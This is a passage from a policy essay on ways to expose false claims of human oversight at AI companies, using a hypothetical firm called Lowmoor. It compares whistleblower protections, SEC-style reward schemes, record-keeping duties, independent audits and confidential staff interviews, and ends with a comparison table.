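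Narrowing the list of violations would be better than narrowing the list of people protected. Limiting the people, as SB 53 did with covered employees, leaves some workers unsure whether the law protects them. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had been dismissed, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress had to amend the act to fix this problem.

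Even with every proposed amendment, the bill would do little to make evidence easier to obtain. It protects any "lawful act" of providing information, and an employer would probably argue that copying confidential files wasn't lawful. It also doesn't require Lowmoor to keep its decision log for longer than it does now.

### An AI whistleblower office that pays rewards

Beri and Baker intended their 30 case studies to help design an AI whistleblower office, which would receive and investigate reports about AI companies. Such an office could pay rewards as the SEC does. When the SEC's penalties in a case exceed $1 million, it pays the people whose information led to them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million, though a few very large awards account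 for much of the total.

In the 2024 financial year the SEC received 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people, or one person for every 531 tips. This ratio understates a serious whistleblower's chances, because two people sent most of those tips. Without them, the ratio is about one person for every 230 tips. Most of the people rewarded in 2024 had also reported years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer tips.

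An AI office would have to find the few useful reports among many weak ones. Spending half an hour on each of 25,000 tips would take about seven full-time staff, which is affordable. Finding qualified people would be harder, because they would have to know, for example, that a log entry marked "approved" may mean only that nobody answered in time. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts or ready access to them. They also suggest deadlines like the EU's, which are seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give the whistleblower feedback.

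The SEC pays whistleblowers only out of penalties it has collected, so an invented report earns nothing, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. This weakens the critics' objection that rewards invite false reports. Rewards probably do attract more weak reports, since sending one takes little effort. The SEC can discourage these by barring people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for rewards. Anyone who wants a reward while staying anonymous must also have a lawyer, who is unlikely to spend time on a hopeless case.

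A reward linked to the size of the penalty could also tempt an employee to let a violation grow, or to skip an internal report that would have fixed the problem the same day. Under the SEC's rules, someone who reports internally and then goes to the agency within 120 days is treated as having reported to the agency on the earlier date. This removes most of the incentive to bypass the company, but an employee could still expect a larger reward from waiting while the violation grows.

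Another objection is that money displaces moral motives. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct and found that offering a reward could sometimes reduce reporting. But *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied real frauds, found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where False Claims Act rewards are common, and only 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may explain only part of the gap, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewards generally discourage reporting.

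A bigger problem is that rewards for AI whistleblowers may be too small. Suppose an engineer's report leads to a fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because the penalty must exceed $1 million. If the AI office dropped that condition, she would get between $100,000 and $300,000. The larger sum is about six and a half months of Anthropic's median pay.

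Now suppose that nobody in AI will hire her again, and her next job pays $200,000. She loses $357,000 a year, or about $1.8 million over five years, ignoring tax and any rise in the value of her shares. The fine would have to be about $6 million to cover that loss if she received 30% of it, or about $18 million if she received 10%.

She also has to decide before she knows the outcome. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance of losing her career and a one-in-five chance of a fine, her expected loss is $595,000, while her expected reward is at most $60,000.

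Larger fines would change this result, as would counting each month of a violation separately. A fund that replaced whistleblowers' lost income would help more, because it wouldn't depend on the size of the fine. But the calculation leaves out one benefit of rewards, which is that employees who can't pay a lawyer by the hour can often hire one for a share of the reward.

Rewards also encourage people to bring good evidence and, unfortunately, to copy more than they need, which could expose them to a lawsuit.

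### Creating evidence before anyone complains

If Lowmoor deletes its decision log after 30 days, neither courage nor money will help an employee recover it. A law could require companies that promise human oversight to keep the records needed to check that promise. Lowmoor would then have to keep its decision log and the history of the settings behind it. The five-year period that SB 53 sets for keeping unredacted documents would suit these records too.

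This would also make reporting safer, because an engineer who knows that the log will still exist in two years has much less reason to take a copy home. But a log can't show whether the reviewer was paying attention, and a dishonest company could falsify it. The duty would apply only to companies that promised human review, so some might stop promising it.

Someone still has to read the records, and independent auditors could do this. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and an auditor with access to Lowmoor's log could check a random sample of actions in a few days. The SI Force, a White House body, has set an earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

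California has focused on who may verify and audit AI. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must be ready by 1 January 2029, and that only registered auditors may carry out covered audits from that date. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Lowmoor follows its safety framework would seem to qualify.

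California's new AI laws may not require companies to have audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for organisations that "can assess" AI systems, and Xinhua's account mentions no duty to hire one, although CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that audits are mandatory. If audits are voluntary, Lowmoor could avoid one in California by not asking for it. Xinhua also reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

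An auditor that Lowmoor chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and other organisations asked the Senate in September to make audits mandatory and independent. Their letter (ARI, 2026) treats these requirements as part of the minimum for a federal law, and lists whistleblower protection among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". That order of priorities is questionable. Independent auditors may do better than a company's own, but in figures Ganz and Koch cite from other industries, whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%.

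The proposed SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, which would avoid the problem of who pays the evaluators. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The act would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

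Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let the government require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". This could make false claims of oversight much easier to prove. If the rule required reviewers to spend at least a minute on each high-risk action, Lowmoor's staffing figures alone would be strong evidence of a violation. But Congress hasn't passed the act, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

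### Interviewing staff in private

Records and audits miss whatever nobody wrote down, such as the manager's remark about letting the queue clear itself at weekends. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore let inspectors interview laboratory staff in confidence. This has domestic precedents, such as the legal right of American workplace safety inspectors to question employees privately.

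Interviews are safer for employees than reports because the inspector starts the conversation. Suppose Lowmoor has 200 technical staff, five of whom know about the weekends, and an inspector interviews 40 people chosen at random. There is about a 68% chance that at least one of the five is interviewed. If each of them has a 50% chance of telling the truth when interviewed, the inspector has about a 41% chance of hearing about the weekends. Lowmoor would then know only that one of the 40 people had talked.

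Privacy is essential to interviews with employees. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility, but with representatives of the inspected country present. In Iraq in 2002, the United Nations demanded private interviews with weapons scientists, but most of the scientists inspectors first approached would not talk without a witness. An AI engineer has far less to fear, but she may still ask for a company lawyer if she thinks going in alone looks disloyal. Interviewing everyone under the same rules would help, as would barring company lawyers from the room while letting employees bring their own.

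| Proposal | Does it make reporting safer? | Does it make evidence easier to obtain? | Status in early December 2026 | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, for employees and contractors | Hardly | Before Congress | Outside evaluators; breaches of state law |
| Whistleblower office with rewards | No, but it compensates some people afterwards | Somewhat, by paying for useful information | An idea without a statute | Fines too small to offset a lost career |
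| Duty to keep oversight records | Indirectly, by reducing the need to copy files | Yes | Partial duties in California and the EU | Ceremonial review and unwritten decisions |
| Independent audits | Indirectly, by finding problems without a whistleblower | Yes | Illinois from 2028; California's register due by 2029 | Auditors who depend on the company for work |
| Confidential staff interviews | Yes, if inspectors question many people | Yes, including about conversations | Proposed for international agreements | Staff who don't trust the promise of confidentiality |

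Audits could create a new risk for employees unless lawmakers also change the whistleblower statutes. Lowmoor's engineer may tell the auditor that "approved" sometimes means that nobody answered. The auditor would be a private firm, and neither of California's two sections clearly names outside auditors as recipients of protected reports. The federal bill might cover her, because it protects reports to anyone "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes can investigate misconduct. California could remove the doubt by adding auditors to its lists of recipients before its register opens.
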